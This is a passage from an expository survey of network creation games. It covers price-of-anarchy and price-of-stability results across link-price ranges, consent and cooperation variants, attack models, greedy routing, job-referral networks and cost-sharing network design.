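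One step in these proofs shows that when the link price α is high, any loop in an equilibrium network must be long. Let *L* be the number of links in the shortest loop. At prices above 2(*n* − 1), each player on the loop has bought exactly one of its links. For any destination in the network, fewer than half of these players need their own link for a shortest route, because the distance to the destination must rise as much as it falls on the way round the loop. At least one player therefore needs its link for shortest routes to at most *n*/2 players. Without the link, that player could go the other way round, which would add at most *L* − 2 steps to each of those routes. The link is worth keeping only if α ≤ (*L* − 2)*n*/2, so *L* must be at least 2α/*n* + 2.

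The higher the price of a link, the longer a loop has to be. At prices above 2*n*, a loop needs at least seven links. Dippel and Vetta assume that such a network contains a loop and mark a tree of shortest routes in it. Players who buy links outside this tree can't be close to one another. Counting the links with this spacing gives a contradiction, so the loop cannot exist.

A network need not be a tree to be efficient, as long as its loops occur only in small parts of it. Àlvarez and Messegué used this to prove that, for any fixed positive ε, the price of anarchy stays below a fixed number whenever α is above *n*(1 + ε). The number depends on ε. *On the Price of Anarchy for High-Price Links*, which they published in 2019, gives a stronger version of the result that limits the number of players in any part of the network that removing one player cannot split. The guarantee is much weaker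 than the factor of 5 for trees. The proof allows the rest of the network to add as many as 250 steps to the greatest distance between two players.

### Cheap links

Demaine and colleagues use two short observations to show that when links are cheap relative to the number of players, equilibria may contain many loops, but the players are close together.

The first is that, in any equilibrium, each player can reach more than *n*/(2α) players within two steps. Otherwise most of the group would be further away, and someone exactly two steps away would lie on the player's routes to more than α of them. Buying a link to that person would shorten the player's total distance by more than the link's price, α.

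If two players, U and V, are at least six steps apart, a link to U would bring V at least one step closer to everyone within two steps of U. Since V has not bought that link, there are at most α such players. There are also more than *n*/(2α) of them, so α must be above √(*n*/2). Below that price, no two players are more than five steps apart, and an equilibrium costs at most six times as much as the star. A similar argument lowers the factor to four for prices below the cube root of *n*/2. With 1,000 players, these price limits are about 22 and 8.

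At higher prices, Demaine and colleagues show that each time the distance roughly triples, the number of players within reach grows by a factor of at least *n*/α, until someone can reach half the group. If α is below *n*^(1−ε), this factor is more than *n*^ε, so about 1/ε triplings are enough. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 4.667 × 3^(1/ε) + 8, with 1/ε rounded up to a whole number. This bound doesn't grow with *n*, but it rises from 50 for ε = 0.5 to about 276,000 for ε = 0.1.

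### Why whole-number prices are worse

Graham, Hamilton and colleagues (2016), in *Anarchy Is Free in Network Creation*, prove a much stronger result for a link price that stays fixed as the group grows. If that price is above 2 and not a whole number, the price of anarchy approaches 1, so in a large enough group even the worst equilibrium costs hardly more than the star.

Whole-number prices are different because players can be exactly indifferent about many links at once. Suppose α = 3 and four core players are all linked to one another. Each also buys links to two outer players who have no other links, for twelve players in all. A core player who drops a link to another core player saves 3, but moves one step further from that player and its two outer players, so its total distance rises by 3. An outer player who buys a link to another core player pays 3 and reduces its total distance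 by 3.

No player gains by changing the links they buy, so the network is an equilibrium. It costs 326, about 1.19 times the 275 for a star of twelve players. As the core grows, this ratio rises towards 1.25. For any whole-number price α, the same design with α − 1 outer players for each core player approaches a ratio of 3/2 − 3/(4α), which is nearly 1.5 when α is large.

At a price of 3.1, core players would start to drop links to one another, and at 2.9 outer players would start to buy more. The proof for other prices uses the same kind of arithmetic. At a price of 3.5, for instance, if player B is two steps from player A, B can be A's gateway to at most two players further out, or A would buy a direct link to B. Most links between players at the same distance from A therefore save their buyer at most 3, which is less than they cost. A player who had bought many of these links could do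 better by linking to A's direct contacts instead. If A has few direct contacts, there are also few such links, and almost all pairs of players are two steps apart, as in a star. If everyone has many contacts, a player could drop all its links, buy a modest number at random and still reach everyone within two steps, so no player's cost can be much higher than the cost of doing this.

The effect may need very large groups. Graham and colleagues prove that, once *n* is above α³, the excess cost is at most

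200α⁶/*f*² × √(log *n* / *n*),

where *f* is the fractional part of α. At a price of 2.5, this formula guarantees an excess below 1% only for groups of about 10¹⁶ players. They note that their constants are probably too generous, so the true loss may shrink much sooner. For groups of ordinary size, however, the factor of 4 from Demaine and colleagues is the stronger guarantee.

### The range that remains unsettled

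The table summarizes these results. Results in rows with ε hold for any fixed ε above 0, and rows overlap where a fixed price has its own result.

| Link price α | Price of anarchy | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | Complete network only |
| 1 to 2 | At most 4/3 | Star is the worst |
| Fixed, above 2, not a whole number | Approaches 1 as *n* grows | Nearly all pairs two steps apart or closer |
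| Fixed whole number, 2 or more | At least 3/2 − 3/(4α) in large groups | Some have a large, fully linked core |
| 2 to the cube root of *n*/2 | At most 4 | Short distances |
| Cube root to square root of *n*/2 | At most 6 | No distance above 5 |
| Square root of *n*/2 to *n*^(1−ε) | Below a number that depends on ε | Distances bounded |
| ***n*^(1−ε) to *n*(1 + ε)** | **At most 2^O(√log *n*)** | **Unsettled** |
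| *n*(1 + ε) to 2*n* | Below a number that depends on ε | Loops only in parts of bounded size |
| Above 2*n* | At most 5 | Trees only |

Most of the unsettled range lies at link prices just below *n*. Demaine and colleagues consider this perhaps the most interesting case, because a link then costs about as much as being one step further from everyone. Neither of the main methods works well here, because links are too cheap to rule out large loops and too expensive for the number of players within reach to grow by a large factor *n*/α in each round.

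The bound 2^O(√log *n*) means 2 raised to the power of some fixed multiple of √log *n*. Demaine and colleagues derive it by increasing the distance fivefold in each round. If the distance at the start of a round is *k*, the number of players within reach grows by a factor of at least *kn*/α. When α is close to *n*, this factor is about *k*, so it starts small and increases from round to round. After about √log *n* rounds, someone can reach half the group. If the multiple in the exponent were 1, the bound would be about 22 for a million players and 80 for a trillion. The bound grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, even the tenth root, but it has no upper limit.

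Demaine and co-authors conjectured that the price of anarchy stays below one fixed number for every link price and group size (the constant price-of-anarchy conjecture). Proving the tree conjecture would confirm this for all prices above *n*, with a bound of 5, but would leave it unresolved for prices just below *n*.

In September 2026, Schlegel said the most important open problem in the area was whether the loss can grow without limit when the link price is a fixed multiple of *n*. The networks that make the loss unbounded in the farthest-player game, at a link price of 1, do not answer this because they are not equilibria of the total-distance game. Nobody had yet found a family of total-distance equilibria whose cost, relative to the star, keeps growing with the number of players.

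## Theory when the rules or the players' aims change

In the farthest-player game, where only the distance to the most distant player counts, the loss can grow without limit. *On Tree Equilibria in Max-Distance Network Creation Games* (Wang, 2021) gives two reasons why players might count distance this way. A cautious player may plan for the worst case, and someone who posts a photo for friends to pass on may care only about how long the last person waits, because the photo travels along many routes at once.

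### The farthest-player game

Wang proves that when the link price α in this game is above 19, every equilibrium is a tree and costs at most three times as much as the efficient network. If an equilibrium network had a loop, some part of it would contain loops and stay connected after the removal of any one player. Players in that part would average at least 2.2 links each within it, but fewer than 2 + 2/*m*, where *m* is (α − 1)/2 rounded up. When α is above 19, *m* is at least 10, so the average would also have to be below 2.2. This is a contradiction, so the network cannot have loops.

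The unlimited losses arise at a price of 1. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the proof, which Schlegel checked and published in September 2026. The proof starts from a network designed by Lavrov, Loh and Messegué, in which each player is a word. In the smallest version, a word consists of two different symbols from an alphabet of 39. Two words are linked if changing the second symbol, or swapping the two symbols, turns one into the other. For example, getting from AB to CD takes three steps, through AC and CA. No two words are more than three steps apart, and any two words without a common symbol are exactly three steps apart.

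The next step is to make two copies of every word and link each word only to its neighbours in the other copy. Words without a common symbol are then three steps apart if they are in different copies and four if they are in the same copy. Finally, a new player goes in the middle of every link and buys both halves, which doubles the distances between words. The resulting network has 2,964 word players, who buy nothing, and 56,316 link players, who buy two links each. For every player of either kind, the most distant player is eight steps away.

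A word player's cost is therefore 8, and it could buy up to eight links before their price alone reached 8. Each player in the network involves at most four symbols, so the buyer and eight contacts involve at most 36 of the 39. Words made from the unused symbols are at least six steps from every contact, and some of them remain at least seven steps from the buyer. Buying links therefore reduces the buyer's farthest distance by at most 1 and costs at least 1, so its total cost does not fall.

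A link player's total cost is 10, with 2 for its two links and 8 for distance. It can't drop both links, because it would then be disconnected. If it has only one link, to any player, someone is eight steps from that contact and so nine steps from the link player, and the total is still 10. If it has two or more links, someone is still at least eight steps away, so the total is at least 10. Nobody therefore gains by changing links.

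Longer words give larger losses. With *k* symbols in each word, unrelated words are 2^*k* − 1 steps apart, and the largest distance in the finished network is 2^(*k*+1). A star of *n* players costs only 3*n* − 2 at this price.

| Symbols per word | Alphabet | Players | Farthest distance | Cost relative to the star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 59,280 | 8 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 105 | 120,382,080 | 16 | 5.99 |
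| 4 | 267 | About 1.35 trillion | 32 | 11.33 |

The ratio nearly doubles with each extra symbol, but the number of players grows so fast that the third network would need far more players than there are people. The ratio grows roughly like 2^√(log₂ *n*). An equilibrium can't do much worse, because an earlier upper bound has the same form with a larger multiple of the square root in the exponent.

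The construction also depends on the price being exactly 1. At 0.99, a word player would buy a link to a word in the other copy to cut its farthest distance from eight to seven. At 1.01, a link player in the smallest network would replace its two links with one link to an unrelated word, because its farthest distance would rise only from eight to nine. Schlegel leaves open which other prices allow unlimited losses, but he rules out very low ones. For example, he proves that the ratio stays below 27 whenever the price is at most 1/√*n*.

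### When both players have to pay

In *The price of selfish behavior in bilateral network formation*, Corbo and Parkes (2005) kept the players' aim from the total-distance game but required both players to agree to a link and each pay α for it. They judged networks by pairwise stability and found that the worst case is worse than when one player can buy a link alone.

To see why, suppose a central player has 100 arms, each a line of ten players, and α is 110. The player at the tip of an arm would save 8,935 in distance by linking to the centre. In the one-sided game it would buy that link at once. Here the centre would also have to pay 110, and the link would save it only 25, because it would get closer only to players in that arm. The centre's best new link would save it 30. A link between two tips would save each of them only 100, all of it on distances to the other's arm.

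No other pair would agree to a link either, and cutting a link would disconnect someone, so the network is pairwise stable. It costs about five times as much as a star. At suitable prices, the loss is greater in larger groups. With 1,000 arms of 1,000 players each and a price just over one million, the network costs about 250 times as much as the star. In the one-sided game, no equilibrium at twice that price costs more than five times as much as the star.

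In general, the price of anarchy under consent is of order √α when α is at most *n*, and of order *n*/√α above that. Corbo and Parkes proved the upper bound, and Demaine and colleagues proved that some stable networks reach it. The loss is therefore greatest when α is close to *n*, the range that is still unsettled in the one-sided game. Consent increases the loss even more in the farthest-player game. Demaine and colleagues show that the loss there is of order *n*/(α + 1) for α up to *n*, so when α is 1 it grows in proportion to the number of players.

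These are worst cases. Corbo and Parkes also compared the average loss in the two games. Requiring consent led to better networks than one-sided buying when links were cheap, and worse ones when links were expensive.

### When groups can change links together

A rule requiring cooperation makes outcomes worse. Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation*, attribute this to pairwise stability, under which two players who add a link cannot change anything else at the same time.

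The network with 100 arms is no longer stable if players can also swap links. The player next to the centre in one arm could drop its link to the second player in the arm and link to the sixth instead. It would still have two links, and its total distance to the rest of the arm would fall from 45 to 29. The extra link would cost the sixth player 110 but bring it four steps closer to almost everyone, which would cut its total distance to the other players by 3,968. Both would gain, and they don't need the second player's consent.

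Friedrich and colleagues work out how the loss shrinks as players become able to coordinate more. The table gives the loss's order of magnitude for prices from 1 to somewhat below *n*². "Constant" means that the loss stays below a fixed number however large the group is.

| Changes that players can make | Price of anarchy | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one link, or add one by agreement | √α up to α = *n*, then *n*/√α | All |
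| Also swap one link for another | log α | Trees |
| One player changes several links, and every new partner must gain | Constant if α is at most √*n*; log α if α is at least *n*^(1/2+ε) | Trees |
| Any three players reorganise their links | Constant | Trees |
| Any group reorganises its links | Constant if α is at most *n*^(1−ε) or at least *n* log *n*; otherwise at most log *n* / log log log *n* | All |

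Coordination in groups of three is thus enough to prevent large losses in trees. This result does not cover networks with loops, and the guarantee for all networks assumes that groups of any size can coordinate. A group may cut links to outsiders without their consent, but it reorganises only if all its members gain.

Corbo and Parkes thought that every equilibrium network of the one-sided game would remain stable when links require consent, but Friedrich and colleagues found counterexamples in the same paper.

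Another remedy is to let outsiders help pay for a link. In the network with 100 arms, a link from the centre to the seventh player in an arm would save 30 for the centre and for each of the 990 players in the other arms. Together they would gain far more than the link costs. In *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games*, Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2009) study a version in which any player can contribute to any link, including one between two others. A network is stable if no group would gain by changing its contributions to a single link. They prove that the loss is at most a fixed power of log *n*, whatever a link costs. For large groups this bound is much smaller than √*n*, even though players still consider only one link at a time.

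Coordination also helps when links need no consent. If any group of players can change its links together, an equilibrium of the total-distance game costs at most twice as much as the efficient network, and at most 1.5 times as much when the link price α is at least 2. Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand (2025) report these earlier results in *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation*, but also report that no network is stable against every group when α is between 1 and 2.

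Their own work again requires consent for links but gives links different lengths, as with fibre-optic cables. Each player pays α times the length of each of their links, and the distance between two players is the total length of the links on the route. If lengths can be arbitrary, coordination does not help much. Some networks that no group can improve on for its members cost at least α + 1 times as much as the best network, and the ratio is at most 2(α + 1) even when groups cannot coordinate. Coordination helps more if a direct link is never longer than a detour through another player, as with straight-line distances on a map. For α up to *n*, letting any group reorganise its links then reduces the worst ratio from order α to order √α.

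### Staying connected under attack

In 2016, Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues introduced a model in which an attacker may destroy part of the network and, unlike in the games so far, the distance between players does not matter. Each player can buy links and can also buy immunity, like a computer owner installing a firewall. The attacker then infects one player without immunity, and the infection spreads along links until it meets immune players. Infected players are destroyed and earn nothing. The others earn 1 for each player they can still reach, counting themselves, minus what they paid for links and immunity.

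If all *n* players could reach one another at no cost, the total payoff would be *n*². Goyal and colleagues had shown that equilibria fall short of this by at most order *n*^(5/3) for two kinds of attacker, one who infects as many players as possible and one who strikes at random. In *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (2025) lower this bound to order *n*, the same order as the shortfall without an attacker. The loss per player therefore stays bounded as the group grows. They prove the same bound for an attacker who chooses the target that leaves the lowest total payoff, a case the earlier work had left open.

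This last proof shows that every sufficiently large equilibrium is connected, that the attack infects only one player, and that losing this player does not split the network. The remaining *n* − 1 players can then all reach one another. Since an equilibrium has at most 2*n* − 4 links, the costs are also small compared with *n*². With 1,000 players, and a price of 2 both for a link and for immunity, the total payoff is at least

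999² − 1,996 × 2 − 1,000 × 2 = 992,009,

out of a conceivable 1,000,000.

The theorem excludes equilibria that have no links or no immune players. This is a serious omission for predicting what selfish players might build, because the empty network is an equilibrium whenever a link costs more than 1. In that network each player reaches only itself, so the total payoff is at most *n*. The theorem shows that if players build a network with some protection, it will be a good one, but it does not show that they will build such a network.

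A player may also buy a link to a part of the network that is certain to be destroyed, if the link makes the attacker spare someone the player depends on. In an example by Doubez and colleagues, such a link raises the number of players its buyer can reach from 2 to 11.

They also construct an attacker who does more harm than the one trying to minimise the total payoff. With prices of 6, there is an equilibrium in which nine players form a connected group and everyone else is isolated. No isolated player gains by joining, because of how this attacker selects targets. The total payoff is *n* + 17, so 1,000 players earn a total of 1,017. An attacker who tries to minimise the total payoff once the network has formed gives players good reasons to build a robust one.

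### Rules for passing on messages

Small devices often cannot store a map of the whole network. They can instead use greedy routing, in which each device passes a message to a neighbour closer to the destination. In *Greedy Routing Reachability Games* by Lenzner and Machaira (2026), players have fixed positions, and each buys as few links as it can while ensuring that it can reach every other player by greedy routing.

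If links carry messages in one direction only, every equilibrium is efficient. A player who passes a message to a neighbour can count on it to arrive, whichever links the neighbour uses, because the neighbour must also be able to reach everyone. Each player's choice therefore has no effect on the others' costs, and when everyone buys as few links as possible, the total number of links is as small as possible.

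If links work in both directions, a link can save the player at the other end from buying one. Players ignore this benefit to others, and equilibria in the plane can have 75% more links than necessary. In the example that proves this, the players form close pairs. Each pair needs one link between its members and six connections to players elsewhere. In the efficient network, every outside link serves the players at both ends, so there are 1 + 6/2 = 4 links per pair. In the bad equilibrium, each outside link serves only its buyer, so there are 1 + 6 = 7 links per pair.

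The loss cannot be much larger. Every network that allows greedy routing must link each player to its nearest neighbour, so none of those links are wasted. At worst, a pair needs eight outside connections, which gives 9 links instead of 5, or 80% too many. Lenzner and Machaira prove that for any arrangement of players, even outside the plane, the equilibrium has fewer than twice as many links as necessary.

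Much larger losses are possible if players also choose when their links are active. In *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* by Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), players pay α for each time slot in which they keep a link active, plus their distances to everyone. A message can use only one link per slot and must follow links in the order of their slots. If every pair has a link and all the links are active only in the first slot, no message can take two steps, so a player who dropped a link would lose contact with the player at the other end. This complete network is therefore an equilibrium for any α.

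A star whose links are all active in two slots would also connect everyone, since messages could reach the centre in the first slot and leave it in the second. With 100 players and a price of 1,000, the complete network costs about 23 times as much as this star. As the price rises, the ratio approaches a quarter of the number of players. No player can start the move to the star alone, because they cannot make the others activate their links in a later slot.

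### Passing on job openings

In most of these games, players misjudge links because links cost money. *Equilibria, Efficiency, and Inequality in Network Formation for Hiring and Opportunity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) describes a loss that arises even when links are free. In its model, each person hears of no job opening with probability *q*, of two with probability *p*, and otherwise of one. People can use only one opening, so anyone with two passes the spare to a randomly chosen contact. If that contact already has an opening, the spare is wasted.

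When links are free, everyone links to everyone, because another contact can only improve a person's own chances. But the best arrangement is separate pairs. If your partner adds a second contact, your chance of receiving their spare opening halves. The new contact gains, but someone with several contacts may now receive two spare openings while another person gets none. In separate pairs, nobody can receive more than one.

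In a pair, a person ends up without an opening only if they hear of none and their partner has no spare, so their chance of getting one is 1 − *q*(1 − *p*). In a large group where everyone is linked to everyone else, the chance is about 1 − *qe*^(−*p*). The difference is greatest when *p* is about 0.55 and *q* about 0.45, which gives each person an 80% chance in pairs and a 74% chance in the complete network. The price of anarchy is then about 1.08. Everyone, including those who keep adding contacts, would be better off in pairs.

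A small link price makes the loss much larger. Suppose people rarely hear of spare openings (*p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.99), having an opening is worth 1, and each contact costs both people 0.0001. People can then settle in a network where each has 98 contacts, which cost each person 0.0098 and leave a payoff of about 0.010, compared with 0.0198 in pairs. If links were free, the loss at these probabilities would be only about 0.3%.

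This is because people keep adding contacts until one more is barely worth its price. When contacts become cheaper, people add more of them, so total spending hardly falls. Most of this spending is wasted for the group because it mainly changes who receives a spare opening. As *p* and the link price both approach zero, with *q* = 1 − *p*, the price of anarchy approaches 2. When the link price is exactly zero, there is no spending, and the only loss comes from misdirected openings.

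## Theory of networks whose costs are shared

In most of the games so far, a player could buy only links that ended at itself. A company that wants to connect two distant offices needs a whole route, and other companies may want to use parts of it. Anshelevich and colleagues, whose example of two cables illustrated the price of anarchy earlier, study a game in which each player chooses a route between the points it needs to connect. The users of each link split its cost equally. Each player tries to pay as little as possible, however long its route is.

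### The equal-split game

The earlier cable example relied on indifference, but a small change removes it. Suppose ten firms share a cable that costs 10, and another cable between the same cities costs 1.01. Each firm pays 1 and would pay 1.01 if it switched alone, so all ten stay, although they would pay only 0.101 each if they all switched. With *k* firms sharing a cable that costs *k*, their total cost can be arbitrarily close to *k* times the minimum.

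No equilibrium can be worse than that, because a player can always switch to its route in the efficient network, where it would pay at most that network's total cost. So in an equilibrium no player pays more than this total, and *k* players together pay at most *k* times as much.

The best equilibrium is much better. To show this, Anshelevich and colleagues use a potential function, a number assigned to every possible choice of routes. If a link costs *c* and has *x* users, it contributes *c*(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*x*) to the potential. Writing *H*(*x*) for the sum in brackets,

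potential = Σ *c* × *H*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all links in use.

A player who becomes the third user of a link pays *c*/3 for it, and the potential also rises by *c*/3. If the player leaves, both fall by *c*/3. When one player changes its route, the potential therefore changes by exactly the change in that player's own payment, regardless of how other players' payments change. Every move that saves the mover money thus lowers the potential. Since there are only finitely many combinations of routes, such moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium.

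The potential also stays close to the total cost of the network. It is never below that cost, because each link in use contributes at least *c*, and never above *H*(*k*) times the cost, because no link has more than *k* users. Now start from the efficient network and let players make money-saving moves until nobody wants to change. The potential cannot have risen, so

cost of the equilibrium ≤ its potential ≤ potential of the efficient network ≤ *H*(*k*) × cost of the efficient network.

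The price of stability for *k* players is thus at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*k*. This sum is about 2.9 for ten players and 7.5 for a thousand, whereas the worst equilibrium for a thousand players can cost a thousand times as much as the optimal network.

### Three players who leave a good network

Sometimes even the best equilibrium costs nearly *H*(*k*) times as much as the efficient network. Suppose three players need to reach the same destination. Player 1 has a private route that costs 1, player 2 has one that costs 1/2 and player 3 has one that costs 1/3. They can also travel free to a hub and share a link that costs 1.01 from there to the destination. All links are one-way.

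| Users of the shared link | Payments of players 1, 2, 3 | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.337, 0.337, 0.337 | 1.010 | 1.852 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 0.505, 0.505, 0.333 | 1.343 | 1.848 |
| Player 1 | 1.010, 0.500, 0.333 | 1.843 | 1.843 |
| Nobody | 1.000, 0.500, 0.333 | 1.833 | 1.833 |

Sharing is efficient, but player 3 can save 0.003 by leaving, which adds 0.333 to the group's cost. The other two then pay more for the shared link, so player 2 leaves, and then player 1 does too. The bottom row is the only equilibrium. As the price of the shared link approaches 1, the ratio approaches 11/6, or about 1.83. With *k* players, the same design gives a ratio that approaches *H*(*k*), so the general bound is the best possible for one-way links.

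This result depends on equal shares. If players pay in proportion to their traffic, the best equilibrium can be far worse. Suppose 20 players have traffic of 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling each time, and each can use either a shared link that costs 1 in total or a private route that costs 0.5. The heaviest user has more than half of the traffic, so it would pay more than 0.5 on the shared link and switches to its private route. The next heaviest is then in the same position, and so on. All 20 end up on private routes at a total cost of 10, whereas under equal shares the best equilibrium would cost at most 3.6.

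The bound still holds if a link costs more with more users, as long as the cost per user does not rise. Delays from crowding can do more harm. Suppose ten players can share a link that costs 1.01 or use a free one, where each of *x* users suffers a delay worth 1/(11 − *x*). The first player to switch to the free link suffers a delay of 0.1 instead of paying 0.101. Each later player gains slightly by switching, until all ten suffer a delay of 1. This is again the only equilibrium, and it costs almost ten times as much as the efficient network. Delays do much less harm if they grow in proportion to the number of users, because the price of stability is then at most 2*H*(*k*).

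In other settings, crowding leaves the best equilibrium efficient but makes the worst one very bad. *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (2026) gives an example on a triangle, with two players at each corner, one bound for each of the other corners. If everyone takes the direct link, each player meets someone coming the other way, and the total cost is 6. No player can gain by being the only one to change direction. If they all travelled round the triangle in the same direction, nobody would meet and the total cost would be 0.

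### When players can offer any payment

Somebody has to impose an equal split. Without that rule, players could negotiate over who pays for what. *Near-Optimal Network Design with Selfish Agents* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2008) analyses such a game, first presented in 2003, before the equal-split version. Each player states how much it will contribute to each link. If the offers for a link cover its cost, the link is built and everyone can use it, including those who paid nothing.

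The worst equilibrium again costs *k* times as much as the cheapest network, because *k* firms can each offer 1 for the expensive cable and nothing for the cheap one. But now there may be no equilibrium. In one example, a square has corners A, B, C and D, and each side costs 1. One player needs to connect A with C, and the other B with D. An equilibrium cannot contain all four sides, because any three are enough for both players, so someone could stop paying for the fourth.

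Suppose they build AB, BC and CD. Only the first player needs AB and only the second needs CD, so each pays for that side alone. At least one of them must also contribute to BC and so pays more than 1 in total. That player would do better to withdraw all its offers and buy the missing side, AD, for 1. The same argument applies whichever side is missing. Under equal splitting, however, the three sides are an equilibrium, because each player pays 1 for its own side and 0.5 for BC, and its other route would also cost 1.5.

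This dispute between two players can make a much larger network inefficient. In a game with *k* players, Anshelevich and colleagues place such a square, whose sides cost almost nothing, beside a main link that costs 1 and would serve the other *k* − 2 players. If that link is built, those players have no reason to help pay for the square, and the two who need it have no stable way to split its cost. In every equilibrium, the group therefore builds a route that costs *k* − 2 and runs through the square. With ten players, even the best equilibrium costs nearly eight times as much as the efficient network. Under the equal-split rule, the best equilibrium costs at most 2.9 times as much.

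The comparison reverses when every player needs to connect one point to the same source. The efficient network is then always an equilibrium of the game with free payments. Suitable payments can be found by starting with the links furthest from the source and working inwards. The players beyond each link share its cost, but none pays more in total than their cheapest alternative would cost. These payments can always cover the link, because otherwise some of the players' alternatives could replace it and make the whole network cheaper, and the efficient network is already the cheapest one.

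The three players at the hub would pay up to 1, 0.5 and 0.333 respectively to avoid using their private routes, which is more than enough to cover the shared link's cost of 1.01. If they can choose their own payments, they could pay 0.5, 0.3 and 0.21, and none of them would leave. Equal splitting fails because player 3's share would be slightly more than 0.333. However, freely chosen payments need not be fair. It would also be an equilibrium for player 1 to pay 1, player 2 to pay 0.01 and player 3 to pay nothing.

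Hoefer (2007), in *Non-cooperative Tree Creation*, extends this good result to players without a common source, if each has two points to connect and the required connections together link all the players' points. In the square, adding a third player who needs to connect A with B meets this condition. Each of the three can then buy one side, and none could pay less by changing what they buy. The result does not extend to players with three points each. Even if they all share a source, the best equilibrium can cost at least *k* − 2 times as much as the efficient network.

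Where no good equilibrium exists, players might still accept a good network if they could not save much by leaving it. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that players can always divide the cost of the efficient network so that nobody pays more than three times what their best alternative would cost. The proof divides each player's payment into three parts, each no more than the cost of that alternative. Hoefer lowers the factor to two when the players' needs link all their points together. Both factors still allow large incentives to leave, so the results are more useful for describing the pressure a planner would have to resist than for predicting what players would do if free to choose.

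### Links that work in both directions

The hub example depends on one-way links. If the players could also travel from the hub to player 3's starting point, they could all share player 3's private route, which costs only 0.333 in total, and nobody would leave it.

Cables and roads usually work in both directions, and in such undirected networks the best equilibrium of the equal-split game seems to be much closer to the optimum, though it can still cost more. Suppose a power line from a station to either of two towns costs 2, and a line between the towns costs 1.01. The efficient network connects one town to the station and the other town to the first, for a total of 3.01. But the town without a direct line would have to pay half of the first line and all of the second, or 2.01, so it builds its own line to the station for 2. The total is then 4, about a third more than necessary. Christodoulou,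 Chung and colleagues prove in *On the Price of Stability for Undirected Network Design* that with two players, the best equilibrium never costs more than 4/3 times the optimum.

| Undirected network | Highest price of stability found | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Three players | About 1.54 | 1.634 |
| Ring | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Common source, with a player at every point | 1.818 | A constant |
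| Common source, with some points unoccupied | 1.862 | Order log *k* / log log *k* |
| Any | 2.245 | Slightly below *H*(*k*) |

The last row has the widest gap. *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (2012) lowered the upper limit slightly, but the limit still grows with the number of players. The worst example known at the time reached only 2.245. *A Characterization of Undirected Graphs Admitting Optimal Cost Shares* (2017) cites a later limit of *H*(*k*/2), which for a thousand players is 6.8 instead of 7.5.

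Progress has been greater for players with a common source. *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2008) lowered the general limit for this case. When there is also a player at every point, Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli proved in *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design* (2013) that the price of stability stays below a fixed number, no matter how many players there are.

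In their proof, players start from the efficient network and move in a carefully chosen order. A player who switches to a new link outside that network at first pays the link's whole cost. A nearby player who joined would pay only half, so if the two had similar costs before, the neighbour gains by following and gives up any new link of its own. Costly new links can therefore survive only if they are far apart, which leaves room for only a few. The order of moves must keep neighbours' costs similar before each such switch, which is harder if some points have no player.

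Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi (2016), in *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games*, extend the result to networks with unoccupied points, if no link joins two of them. They describe the constant as large, and the general question with a common source was still open when they wrote. The potential function alone cannot settle that question because, as they report, Kawase and Makino showed that the equilibrium with the lowest potential can cost more than any fixed multiple of the optimum, even with a player at every point.

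There is some reason to expect that the loss is bounded by a constant in general. *Improved bounds on the price of stability in network cost sharing* examines a wider class of outcomes that includes every equilibrium, and proves that with a common source the best of these outcomes is within a constant factor of the optimum. Outcomes in this class share many properties with equilibria, and existing methods for constructing bad examples do not distinguish between the two, so those methods cannot produce a loss that grows without limit.

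### Rival providers

So far, players have gained from sharing links. Companies competing for customers often build separate networks instead, and may duplicate each other's lines, as rival railways did in Victorian Britain. Rossin's undergraduate thesis, *Steiner Tree Games* (2016), examines three models of such competition. Each provider starts from its own location and builds a tree of links to the customers it wants to serve, paying the full price of every link. The models differ in what happens when two providers reach the same customer.

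In the first model, providers that reach the same customer split the customer's value equally. Suppose a customer is worth 2 and each of two providers can reach it with a link that costs 0.9. One provider alone would earn 1.1, but the other could then enter and earn 0.1, because its half of the value is 1. In the only equilibrium, both build a link and their total profit is 0.2. As the cost of a link approaches 1, this total approaches zero, while a single provider would still earn about 1. Because this model uses payoffs instead of costs, the price of anarchy and the price of stability compare the best total profit with the equilibrium total, and both are unlimited.

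The second provider enters because it takes half of the first one's revenue, although it serves nobody new. This looks wasteful if only profits count, but customers may value having a choice. Rossin suggests adding a bonus to the total for each customer with several providers. With two providers, the bonus is half of the customer's value, so it would be 1 in this example. Two links would then be worth 1.2 and one link 1.1, so the duplicate link would be efficient. Whether competition leads to too many links therefore depends on how much customers value a second provider.

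Rossin's second model assumes a price war. A customer reached by two providers pays neither and keeps the whole value, which still counts towards the group's total. A provider that enters a rival's market now pays for a link and earns nothing, while one that reaches a new customer earns that customer's full value. In both cases, the provider's gain equals the change in that total, so no provider can gain by leaving the best arrangement, and the price of stability is 1.

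The worst equilibrium can still be arbitrarily bad, because the fear of a price war keeps other providers from challenging an incumbent. For example, a customer may be worth 2, and provider 1 can reach it for 1.9 and provider 2 for 0.9. The total payoff should be 1.1, with provider 2 serving the customer. Once provider 1 serves the customer, however, it earns 0.1 and has no reason to leave, and provider 2 would lose 0.9 in a price war if it entered. Provider 1 would not agree to a switch either, since it would give up its profit and the model does not allow provider 2 to compensate it.

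In the third model, providers bid for customers next to their networks. The provider with the cheapest connecting link wins and charges what the connection would have cost the second-cheapest bidder. A provider who wins a customer from a rival therefore earns exactly what the rival no longer has to spend. Each provider's gain again matches the group's, so the price of stability is 1. But two providers can build into each other's half of the market and reach a point where neither can profitably change its network alone. The total can then fall from just over 2 to almost nothing.

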